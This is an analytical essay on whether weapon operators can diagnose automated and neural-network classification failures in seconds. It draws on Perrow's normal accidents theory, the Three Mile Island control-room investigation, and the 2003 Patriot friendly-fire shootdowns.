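# Can weapon operators diagnose neural-network failures in real time?

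## What an operator must work out when an automated weapon fails

An air-defence system follows objects in the sky with radar and other sensors, shows each one on a screen as a moving symbol (a "track"), and labels it as, for example, a friendly aircraft, an airliner or a hostile missile. An operator supervises the system and can approve, refuse or stop an engagement. Suppose a track labelled "missile" is closing on the operator's own ship and the software recommends firing. The operator has a few seconds to work out whether the label is right. A real missile may sink the ship if the operator waits, but firing on a mislabelled track may kill the crew of a friendly jet.

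Something similar happened in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg belonged to a US Navy group facing attacks by Houthi forces in Yemen, whose fire had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide (Fortune, 2024). According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the ship fired two missiles at two US jets between 11:25 and 11:26 at night, hitting the first and missing the second by a plane length or two. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the investigators' reconstruction, in which the group's legal officer saw friendly ("blue") markings at 11:25, within about a minute of the firing, on a contact that the Navy had identified as an anti-ship cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting.

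Traditional air-defence software assigns identities using rules that engineers wrote, based on features such as speed, altitude and route. Newer weapons and targeting aids increasingly rely on learned perception, in which a neural network trained on examples recognises the object in the sensor data. Does this make it harder for operators to work out what has gone wrong? Have on-screen explanations helped people who have seconds to decide?

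### Detection, diagnosis and response

An operator must do three separate things to cope with a wrong label. The first is detection, which means noticing that the output is wrong or has become unreliable. The second is diagnosis, which means working out what has failed and why, well enough to choose the right response. The third is to respond safely and in time.

Researchers who study other control rooms make similar distinctions. *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a study for the European air-traffic agency EUROCONTROL, defines detection as realising or suspecting that something is wrong, before anyone has located the cause. *Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work* (McCann, Spirkovska and Smith), a NASA paper on spacecraft warning systems, lists fault detection, diagnosis, troubleshooting and the assessment of consequences as separate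 tasks.

A person can notice a fault without knowing the true situation, and can respond well without knowing the cause. Shorrock and Straeter interviewed thirty air-traffic staff, who described both cases, as well as faults that are hard to notice at all. Sometimes the height readout for an aircraft jitters by 500 feet, and a controller who spots this knows that something is wrong but not how high the aircraft is. The computer sometimes swaps the data labels of two aircraft. The screen then looks normal, and the controller may find out only when the wrong aircraft obeys an instruction. A controller with bad radar data sometimes just switches to another radar and leaves the cause to the engineers, which is a good response that requires almost no diagnosis.

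An operator may also understand the fault but have no way to act on it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) discusses the Harpy, a munition that circles for over two and a half hours looking for enemy radars to dive into. An operator who learned that Harpies were mistaking friendly radars for hostile ones could stop launching them, but might be unable to recall those already in the air.

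The controller's shortcut works because there is usually a safe fallback, such as a second radar or coordination by telephone. The operator with the "missile" track has no such fallback. Holding fire is safe only if the label is wrong, so the response depends on at least a rough diagnosis. The operator needs to know whether the software has misread one object, the sensor is feeding bad data to every track, or two tracks have swapped identities. If two tracks have swapped, the real missile may be travelling under a friendly aircraft's symbol. Nobody on the ship has to find the faulty line of code. Real-time diagnosability is the degree to which an operator can work out which kind of failure has occurred before the consequences become unstoppable.

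How long the operator has to diagnose a failure depends partly on how work is divided between operator and machine. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory paper on air defence, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At step six, the operator has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. Slow diagnosis therefore delays or prevents a shot at step five, but can result in a shot at the wrong target at step six. Scharre's account of risk centres on how long a failing weapon runs before someone corrects it, because that determines how much damage it can do. This includes the time a person needs to understand that the weapon is failing and choose a remedy.

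People are also rather bad at supervising automation. In a laboratory flight simulation that Shorrock and Straeter describe, non-pilots flew and managed fuel while an automated engine monitor occasionally failed. They were 60% less likely to catch a failure when the monitor's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. In a simulated air-to-ground attack, pilots given a bad cue were still very likely to choose the object it pointed at, although the display plainly showed the true target. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking.

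### Why some systems leave operators short of understanding and time

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and concluded that certain systems will occasionally fail in ways their operators can't handle, however hard everyone tries. His book *Normal Accidents* sorts systems along two dimensions.

Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot readily see or understand. Components share connections, feedback loops run between them, and operators have to infer the state of the system from indirect information. An assembly line lacks this complexity, because a breakdown in the middle doesn't interact in unexpected ways with one near the end. Tight coupling means a process has so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Steps can't be delayed, they run in a fixed order,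 and the only reserves are those the designers built in.

Complexity and tight coupling are each survivable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can reverse a bad decision next month. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so everybody understands its failure, even though it may be impossible to stop. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, operators lack the understanding to choose a remedy and the time to acquire it. Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a set of course notes on Perrow's 1984 book, quotes his description of the interactions in such systems as "incomprehensible for some critical period of time".

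The notes also describe how an operator facing ambiguous signs makes a tentative guess, which becomes a mental model of the situation. If the next few observations fit, the operator forgets that it was a guess and is puzzled by later contradictions instead of treating them as clues. The "missile" track could easily lead to this mistake. Suppose the ship queries it with IFF (identification friend or foe), equipment that signals an aircraft's transponder to establish whether the aircraft is friendly, and gets no reply. That fits a missile, but it also fits a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

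Perrow classes weapon systems as complex and tightly coupled. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity makes a crisis harder to manage, but they find his definitions vague and object to his rating whole industries at once. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred a system's complexity and coupling partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular. Leveson and colleagues also point out that engineers choose how tightly a system is coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers keep aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes.

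That criticism seems right, and it also applies to weapons. A system that waits for approval has slack that a system that acts unless vetoed in time lacks, even if both use identical sensors, though no designer can slow down the incoming missile. Perrow also reserved the term "normal accident" for unforeseen combinations of failures. A network that misreads one image is a single component failure, but it becomes a normal accident when the wrong label combines with a silent transponder and a crew that has just survived a real attack.

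### How a neural network arrives at "missile"

A computer receives an image as a grid of numbers that record each pixel's brightness. An image classifier, the most relevant kind of network here, multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the output to another layer that does the same. After many layers, the network produces one score for every label on a fixed list. For a blurred infrared picture, the scores might be 5.0 for missile, 3.0 for aircraft and 2.5 for drone. A standard formula converts these scores into percentages that add up to 100, here 82%, 11% and 7%, and the software displays the largest as "missile, 82%". People often read this percentage, called the confidence score, as the probability that the answer is right, but it may not be.

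Engineers run thousands or millions of labelled images through the network, and an algorithm adjusts each weight to reduce the error. The finished classifier contains no written rule that defines a missile, so an operator who doubts its label has no such rule to check it against.

The classifier must also choose from a fixed list. It will label a weather balloon a missile, aircraft or drone, because the shares have to add up to 100% across those three. The balloon is an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data on which the network was trained, and nothing in the procedure above raises an alarm about it. In one of the control centres that Shorrock and Straeter visited, a yellow cross appears over the radar picture when the processing behind it fails. No such warning appears when the classifier misreads an image, and the wrong label is displayed in the same place and typeface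 as a right one.

### What designers add to the screen

Designers have tried several ways to supply the missing warning. One is a confidence display, which shows the classifier's score as a number, a bar or a colour. It helps the operator judge how far to rely on a label, so it is mainly useful for detecting a failure. If the label "missile" usually has a score of 98% and this time has 55%, the operator has a reason to look again but no hint of what is wrong.

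A saliency map is an overlay on the image, often coloured like a heat map, that marks the parts a method credits with most influence on the network's output. The operator needs to know what in the picture produced the label. If the bright patch is on a glint of sun beside the object, something has probably gone wrong, and the operator has some idea what. A patch on the object itself is harder to use, because it shows where the influential pixels are but not why they produced the label "missile" rather than "jet".

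A transparency display shows the information and options a decision aid used and how it reached its advice. For the track above, it might list speed, altitude, heading, the unanswered IFF query and the alternatives that the software ranked lower. The operator can then check whether it left out something they know, for instance that a friendly jet reported a transponder fault ten minutes ago. This kind of display comes closest to supporting diagnosis, but it takes the longest to read. McCann and colleagues argue that automated diagnosis is useful to spacecraft crews only if its display lets them understand it quickly.

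### Counting what operators catch

Experimenters test whether a display helps by giving people a mixture of correct and wrong advice and counting how often they accept or refuse it. Accepting correct advice is called a hit, and refusing wrong advice is called a correct rejection. Of the usual measures, correct rejection comes closest to catching a failure. The invented figures below are for an operator who receives 100 recommendations, 80 of them correct, under three conditions.

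| Condition | Hits (of 80) | Correct rejections (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added display | 76 | 6 | 82 | 1.1 |
| Display A | 58 | 14 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Display B | 76 | 14 | 90 | 2.2 |

With no added display, the operator makes 82 right decisions but misses 14 of the 20 failures. With Display A, the operator catches more than twice as many failures but also refuses 22 good recommendations, up from 4. Display A makes the operator more cautious but no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

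Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Its usual measure is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice), where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often scores zero. Response bias is the readiness to accept advice, whatever its quality. Display A shifts only the bias. Display B raises sensitivity, which is what designers of explanations hope for. Researchers who report only the share of right decisions, or only the number of failures caught, can mistake one effect for the other.

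### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments with people are the only evidence of this kind that can show that the display caused a change in hits and correct rejections. But they are less realistic than actual weapon use, because the participants are often not weapon operators, no lives are at stake, and failures must be frequent enough to measure. One recommendation in five is wrong in the table, but in a fielded weapon it might be one in thousands, and people who rarely encounter failures are worse at spotting them.

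Tests of networks without people can establish whether a confidence score or a saliency map differs between right and wrong outputs. An operator can't use either one to detect an error unless it differs, and even then these tests don't show whether a tired person would notice the difference. The Explainable AI program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid teams to build explanation methods and test them on users. Its results therefore provide evidence about both the networks and the people using them, but only for the tasks the teams chose.

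Accident investigations examine real operators, weapons and time pressure, and can sometimes establish to the minute who understood what. But they usually lack a comparison with safe operation. Perrow observes that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, without checking plants that had both and ran safely. He adds that investigators are seldom disinterested and tend to blame operators first. Theory can predict which failures to expect and how they would arise, but not how often. Reports from military trials and combat come closest to the case of the "missile" track, but most are from armed forces and manufacturers, who decide what to release. After combat, it is also often impossible to establish what the target was.

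## Why operators at Three Mile Island could not tell what was happening

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is the central case in Perrow's theory. The crew had no neural network to question and had hours to work, where a weapon operator has seconds, yet they took more than two hours to find one open valve. Investigators can follow their reasoning unusually closely because the operators testified at length and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, produced a log accurate to a tenth of a second.

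The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water in a closed loop, under enough pressure to keep it liquid far above its usual boiling point. The hot water passed through two steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer was attached to the loop and held water with steam above it. The steam absorbed sudden changes in pressure, and the crew used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole loop contained. A relief valve at the top of the tank was designed to open if the pressure got too high. Water has to cover a reactor's core even after the chain reaction stops, because the fuel keeps producing heat.

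### The first eight minutes

Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) reconstructed the first 150 minutes of the accident for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance*. At about 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, water got into some compressed-air lines and caused valves in the steam generators' water supply to close. The feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down. With less heat leaving the reactor's cooling loop, the pressure rose. As designed, the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down after about eight seconds.

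Three emergency pumps started automatically to replace the lost feedwater. An operator saw that the pumps were running and their control valves were opening, and inferred that water was reaching the steam generators. None was getting through, because two other valves on the same pipes were closed. Those valves are normally open, so he had no particular reason to check them, and a tag hanging on the panel hid the lights for one of them. The steam generators boiled dry within about two minutes, and it took about eight minutes for an operator to notice the closed valves and open them. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), thinks someone left them shut after a routine test. He calls this the most blatant operator error of the accident, though apparently not an important cause of it.

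The relief valve mattered far more. About twelve seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power that held it open, and a red light on the panel went out. The light's label read "Light on - RC-RV2 open", so the crew thought the valve had closed when the light went out. But the light showed only whether the control system was sending the valve a signal to open. The valve had stuck open, and the loop's water was escaping through it.

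Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen to 1,640 pounds per square inch, low enough to start the emergency cooling pumps, which inject water into the loop at high pressure. The crew saw the water level in the pressurizer climbing quickly. At three and a half minutes it passed its upper limit of 260 inches, on a gauge that ended at 400, and they inferred that the loop was getting too much water. Their training stressed that they must never let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because the plant would then lose its steam cushion. Between four and five minutes in, an operator stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the rest.

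The loop was actually running short of water. When a pressurizer leaks at the top, its water level can rise while the pressure falls. About six minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor also began to boil, and the steam pushed more water into the pressurizer. From then on, the pressurizer level was not a reliable guide to how much water covered the core, and no instrument measured that directly. The crew kept the injection throttled until about 100 minutes into the accident. Malone and colleagues put the average net flow over that period at 70 gallons a minute, while the emergency procedure required at least 250 through each injection line.

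### Two hours of plausible explanations

The control room's 750 alarm indicators were not grouped by function or ranked by importance. More than a hundred went off within minutes, and one operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. According to Perrow, the operators had to switch alarms off because so many were sounding and blinking at once. The computer printout ran up to an hour and a half behind events.

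By the end of the first hour, the crew knew several things that pointed to the open relief valve. The pressure stayed low although they were running water in and out of the loop at normal rates. The tank that collects water from the relief valve had burst and flooded the sump of the reactor building. The pipe leading out of the relief valve was at about 280°F, while the pipes from the neighbouring safety valves were at about 220°F.

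The operators thought they knew why the relief valve's pipe was hot. The valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe always ran warm, and the valve had opened briefly at the start of the accident. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and another required operators to close a backup valve on the same line at 130°F. But the shift supervisor later testified that he had seen readings of about 200°F before the accident, and the crew discounted the high temperature. They also had no guidance on how fast the pipe should cool or how much hotter than neighbouring pipes it could safely be. Perrow writes that the operators read about 230°F from the display, while the delayed printout recorded 285°F. He suspects that they misread the display because the higher number didn't fit what they already believed. The gauges for the burst tank were on a panel outside the main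 operating area, and no chart recorded how their readings had changed.

The crew had other faults to deal with too. Trouble in the system that returns condensed steam to the steam generators kept the shift supervisor and one of the two control-room operators busy for most of the first hour. Then one of the steam generators appeared to be leaking, which would explain the water in the sump and the rising pressure in the reactor building. At about 87 minutes the operators isolated it. The pressure in the building dropped slightly, which seemed to confirm the leak, but the relief valve was causing both symptoms. A few minutes later they let the other steam generator boil dry. Malone and colleagues think an operator meant to send water to it but turned the wrong control, because the panel arranged two sets of valves in opposite orders.

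Meanwhile, the four pumps that circulated water through the core were vibrating because they were moving a mixture of water and steam, another sign that the coolant was boiling. The crew saw the vibration alarms and, fearing damage to the pumps, stopped two of them at 74 minutes and the other two at 101. They expected the water to keep circulating by itself as hot water rose and cool water sank. Steam in the loop prevented this, and large parts of the core were probably uncovered soon afterwards.

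At about 138 minutes, the people in the control room finally interpreted the difference between the pipe temperatures as a sign that the relief valve might be leaking. They closed the backup valve on that line, called the block valve. The pressure in the building fell immediately and the pressure in the loop began to rise, so they now knew where the water had been going. Malone and colleagues credit people who were "fresh to the problem". One of the operators gave two versions in testimony. In one, a supervisor coming on shift suggested closing the valve. In the other, the crew closed it because they couldn't think of anything else to try, which would mean they acted before they had diagnosed the leak.

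After finding the leak, the operators still did not know how much water they had lost. They waited most of another hour before restarting full emergency injection, although radiation alarms were sounding by 150 minutes into the accident. Perrow reports that one supervisor believed on the first morning that the core was badly damaged but didn't mention it to anyone else at the plant. Others, including experts who had come to help, reached that conclusion a day or more later. The crew therefore detected early that something strange was happening, but took more than two hours to diagnose the leak and far longer to grasp the condition of the core.

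### Perrow's case that nobody could have understood it in time

In Perrow's view, the operators could not understand the sequence of events as it happened, and people in that position assume that something familiar is happening and act on that. He quotes a supervisor who said they knew the situation was different, but "each time we made a decision it was based on something we knew about". Perrow also cites the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who said that "I'll see it when I believe it" is as true as "I'll believe it when I see it", meaning that an operator who can't imagine a combination of faults will not see the evidence for it.

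This is why Perrow objects to calling the crew's decisions errors. Most were what he calls "retrospective errors", which nobody would have classed as mistakes until the accident was understood. His main example is the decision to cut back the emergency injection. The crew had to choose between a danger they could see, a pressurizer about to fill, and one that none of their instruments showed. A member of the presidential commission on the accident remarked that operators have to make this decision before they can know it is wrong, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed. Perrow also notes that operators who break a rule and succeed attract no attention, so investigators see only the violations that ended badly.

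The crew dismissed a sudden spike in pressure as a possible instrument fault because it passed so quickly. They were wrong, but instruments really were malfunctioning that day. Perrow describes the "warnings" that investigators find afterwards as mostly noise at the time. Utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports of safety-related events every year, and people could tell which ones mattered only in hindsight.

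Training can't fix this, he argues, because instructors prepare crews for the accidents that designers have anticipated, usually with one main cause. The number of possible combinations of failures is almost limitless. He therefore rejects Babcock & Wilcox's account, in which one valve failed and the operators should have followed the correct procedure. He attributes the accident to the way the system's parts interacted.

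### The case that the control room was badly designed

Malone and colleagues also defended the operators, but for a different reason. They built a full-scale model of the control room from 280 photographs, and the crew on duty that morning walked them through its actions. They also assessed the panels, procedures and training against accepted standards.

The panels that covered the reactor loop, the pressurizer and the steam side of the plant failed to meet 91% of the applicable standards for displays. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels behind them. Operators had themselves made 800 changes to the labels. The relief valve's light broke a rule in the US military's design standard. Under that rule, designers must not use the absence of a signal to mean that all is well, and a display should show what the equipment has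 done rather than what someone has commanded it to do.

The procedure for a loss of coolant did not help either, because it listed low pressure and a low pressurizer level as symptoms, and the crew saw low pressure with a high level. They had not been taught about this combination. The crew spent only 5% of their training time on a simulator, although Malone and colleagues considered diagnosis the essential skill of the job and simulation the best way to teach it. The training programme still met all government standards.

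Malone and colleagues also checked whether the crew was simply weak. The shift supervisor had the highest score of any operator at the reactor in the latest requalification exam, and the two control-room operators were in the top half. Malone and colleagues found no evidence in the interviews that fatigue or poor reasoning had played a significant part. They accepted that the operators didn't know enough to diagnose the accident, but attributed this to "inadequacies in design, training and procedures". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found the training deficient, but put more weight on the operators' improper decisions, which it said had turned a minor incident into a serious one.

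### Was it incomprehensible or just badly displayed?

If the strong version of Perrow's argument is right, better instruments and training would not have revealed the problem in time, but they probably would have if Malone and colleagues are right.

Some of the best evidence against Perrow comes from his own article. Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977. He predicted that operators would worry about filling the pressurizer and cut back the injection. This type of relief valve had also failed at least eleven times at other plants. One of those failures, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. The operators there also saw the pressurizer readings rise and cut back the injection, but they soon found the stuck valve and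 isolated it. Clearly people could understand this sequence, both in advance and during an accident. However, Davis-Besse was running at only about 9% power, so its crew had an easier problem and more time.

The way the leak was found also counts against the claim that the accident was strictly incomprehensible. Newcomers found it using pipe temperatures that the crew had had for over an hour. They were looking at the same bad panel, which makes it hard to blame the panel alone, but they lacked the history that made the hot pipe seem normal to the crew. Malone and colleagues account for this by arguing that good training teaches operators to interpret the plant's present state independently of what it was doing last week, though that may be a lot to expect from training.

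Perrow can reasonably reply that the experts were confused too. A Babcock & Wilcox official who blamed the operators still called the indicators' behaviour "mysterious". An engineer at the company tried to warn other plants after the Davis-Besse incident, but the warning was held up for months, partly because some colleagues feared that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer. The operators were doing what some of the company's specialists would have recommended.

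The most useful evidence would come from giving several crews the same failure, with the old light and with a true valve-position indicator. Malone and colleagues ask whether a different crew could have done better, but they used their model to trace the operators' movements and check the timeline, not to make this comparison. Without such a test, counting design faults can't establish which ones mattered. Control rooms at other plants also had design faults.

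The design explanation still looks stronger for this accident. The crew misunderstood the situation largely because of one misleading light, and a sensor on the valve itself would have contradicted it. Perrow's broader claim still stands, because it is about combinations of failures that nobody has anticipated, and fixing one does little to prevent the next. But the claim is hard to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, criticizes the theory for applying to only a very small category of accidents and, like Leveson and colleagues, for its vague definitions.

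### Keeping the core safe before knowing the cause

The old emergency procedures were organised by event, so the crew had to decide what kind of accident they were in before they could find the procedure for it. At Three Mile Island, this meant they could not use the instructions when they most needed them. Malone and colleagues cite a draft industry report which concluded that the loss-of-coolant procedure was relevant from 13 seconds into the accident but not in effect until 138 minutes, when the crew closed the block valve.

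After the accident, the industry moved to symptom-based procedures. Under these procedures, the crew monitors a few conditions that must hold in any emergency, such as that the chain reaction has stopped, the core has enough cooling, and the containment building is intact. If one is under threat, the crew restores it before looking for the cause.

Between about 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the coolant loop was at roughly 1,015 psi and 550°F. Water at that pressure boils at about 548°F, so the two readings together showed that the coolant was boiling, whatever the pressurizer gauge showed. If the crew had been following a rule to keep injecting water until the coolant was safely below its boiling point, they would have left the pumps running without needing to know that the relief valve was open. But they would still have had to believe the pressure and temperature readings over the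 pressurizer gauge, which they were used to trusting.

A rule like this works when one response is acceptable under almost every plausible diagnosis. Too much water can damage parts of the plant, but too little can melt the core, so injecting water is the safer choice for a crew that doesn't know which problem it has. The operator with the "missile" track has no comparably safe response to use when the diagnosis is uncertain.

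The default can be wrong even at nuclear plants. Perrow pointed out that the new instructions to keep injecting simply shifted the risk towards filling the pressurizer. He also claimed, without giving a source, that these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later and that the industry then moved back towards the old ones.

The other major remedy was the safety parameter display system (SPDS), a screen that brings together the most important readings. The NRC made it a requirement for all nuclear power plants in November 1980, as Eckenrode, Lapinsky and Ramirez (1988) recount in *Lessons learned from the NRC review of the SPDS*. NRC guidance describes it as a concise display of critical variables that helps operators determine "rapidly and reliably" whether the plant is safe. *A history and overview of the safety parameter display system concept* calls it a detection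 aid. The Three Mile Island crew had already detected that something was wrong, but a good display could still have helped by directing their attention away from the pressurizer and towards the boiling coolant, even if it showed nothing about the valve.

A National Academies panel that reviewed nuclear safety research in the late 1980s approved of these changes but thought the industry had stopped too soon. It used Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprises. After a situational surprise, people can work out how to adapt from what they already know. A fundamental surprise shows them that their beliefs conflict with reality, so they have to revise those beliefs, usually in stages. The panel classed Three Mile Island as a fundamental surprise, along with Pearl Harbor and the launch of Sputnik. It considered better training, simulators, procedures and displays a first stage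 of learning, but thought the industry had then begun to treat the accident as merely situational and to apply technical solutions to human problems. The panel also wanted research on management, staffing and regulation, since a crew that is tired or distrusts its equipment may handle an emergency badly even with excellent displays.

There is good evidence that plants adopted the remedies, but much less that the remedies worked. According to NRC figures from about 1990, 114 licensed plants had completed 13,665 of the 13,863 applicable items in the post-accident plan, or about 99%. Quality was more uneven. In *Information Notice No. 86-10* (1986), NRC alerted plants to malfunctions in the safety displays after a survey of operating reactors. Eckenrode and colleagues reported that audits that began in 1985 had found no serious safety concerns but many problems with meeting the basic requirements.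 Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues extended the review to displays at 57 reactors in *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems* (1989).

Auditors can verify that a display is installed and that its readings are correct. Testing whether it helps operators protect the core sooner requires giving crews the same emergency with and without the display. Researchers later did something closer to this in simulator experiments with licensed nuclear crews.

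## Accident investigations of weapons with conventional software

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army units fired Patriot air-defence missiles in eleven engagements, nine of them against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both times, the operators believed a missile was coming. These figures come from *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two accidents.

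Patriot's computer classified tracks using criteria that people had programmed. The public findings on USS Gettysburg don't suggest that a neural network mislabelled the jets either. The two cases therefore give some idea of how well operators could diagnose wrong labels before weapons used neural networks to classify targets.

### A Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down an RAF Tornado returning from Iraq, instantly killing both men aboard. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar signals, apparently heading straight for the crew's own radar. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*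 (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began descending towards its base. The RAF board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

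The Tornado had not replied because its IFF had a fault, most likely in the power supply. The airmen didn't know this, because certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning. Like the operators who trusted the valve light at Three Mile Island, they had no reason to think anything was wrong. Ground crew had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked its switches at the right times, yet the board found no firm evidence that the IFF answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for returning without IFF, but the crew could follow it only if they knew the equipment had failed.

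The Patriot crew queried the track, but the missing reply had also helped produce the label, so it was hardly an independent check. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form of IFF called Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

A view of the wider airspace would have been more useful, because it did not depend on the Tornado's transponder. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a better picture the crew would have been more likely to make the correct diagnosis, that the track was a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working. Most of the evidence for this was outside the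 battery.

The crew could also have waited. The board concluded that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the original classification had been right, and the crew had little reason to expect it to change. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

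### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how units tried to get a "second look" after the Tornado was lost. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

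On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure. As the interceptor neared the expected target, its own seeker began searching, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on an F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

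The director needed to realise that the track was false and that ordering the launchers to get ready would make them fire. Knowing more about how jets and missiles fly would not have helped him with the launchers, and it may not have helped much with the track. Hawley's 2007 report says the F/A-18 was misclassified as a ballistic missile, which suggests that the operators could have compared the label with the behaviour of a real object. In his 2017 account, however, the track did not correspond to any object until the seeker found one.

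An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it judged that he had enough evidence to call off the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this judgment obvious hindsight bias, and he has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

Fox News reported a third incident from the same weeks: a Patriot system tracked another US fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed a radar in response. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles during the invasion.

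### Undisciplined automation and misuse

In 2004 the Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked by email how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He had seen what he called "absolute trust in automation" and wanted to know how his branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

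The team's first finding was what Hawley calls "undisciplined automation". Designers had automated functions, and users had adopted them, without properly considering the effect on human performance. Operators had to handle whatever the system couldn't, but during design and testing, little thought had gone into what those tasks were or whether a person could reasonably do them.

A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where the sky is more cluttered and objects are easier to misidentify. Yet the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it was under way. Hawley's early studies supported keeping Patriot out of automatic mode against aircraft, and the Army's initial guidance was not to use it. That changed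 after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles made the Army far more confident in it.

The second finding was misuse by the crews, meaning automation bias. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley writes that his team took care not to blame the crews too much, since they had done what the Army trained them to do. A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and the warning never reached operator training or written procedures. Users therefore went on believing that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. This missing warning matters more for diagnosis than the crews' general trust in the machine, because an operator can hardly work out in one minute that a known fault has occurred if nobody has told him about it.

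A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also examined Patriot's performance. It concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. But it also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's post on the report, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, quotes the task force as saying that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it.

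Hawley was not a neutral investigator. He had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992, and the accidents proved him right. But his warning was not hindsight, because he had put it in the first draft of *The Human Side of Automation* eleven years before the accidents. He recalls a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team telling him that the draft had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

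### How much training would be enough?

The Army's board criticised the crews' training for teaching "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. Hawley reports that it also considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot engagements had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

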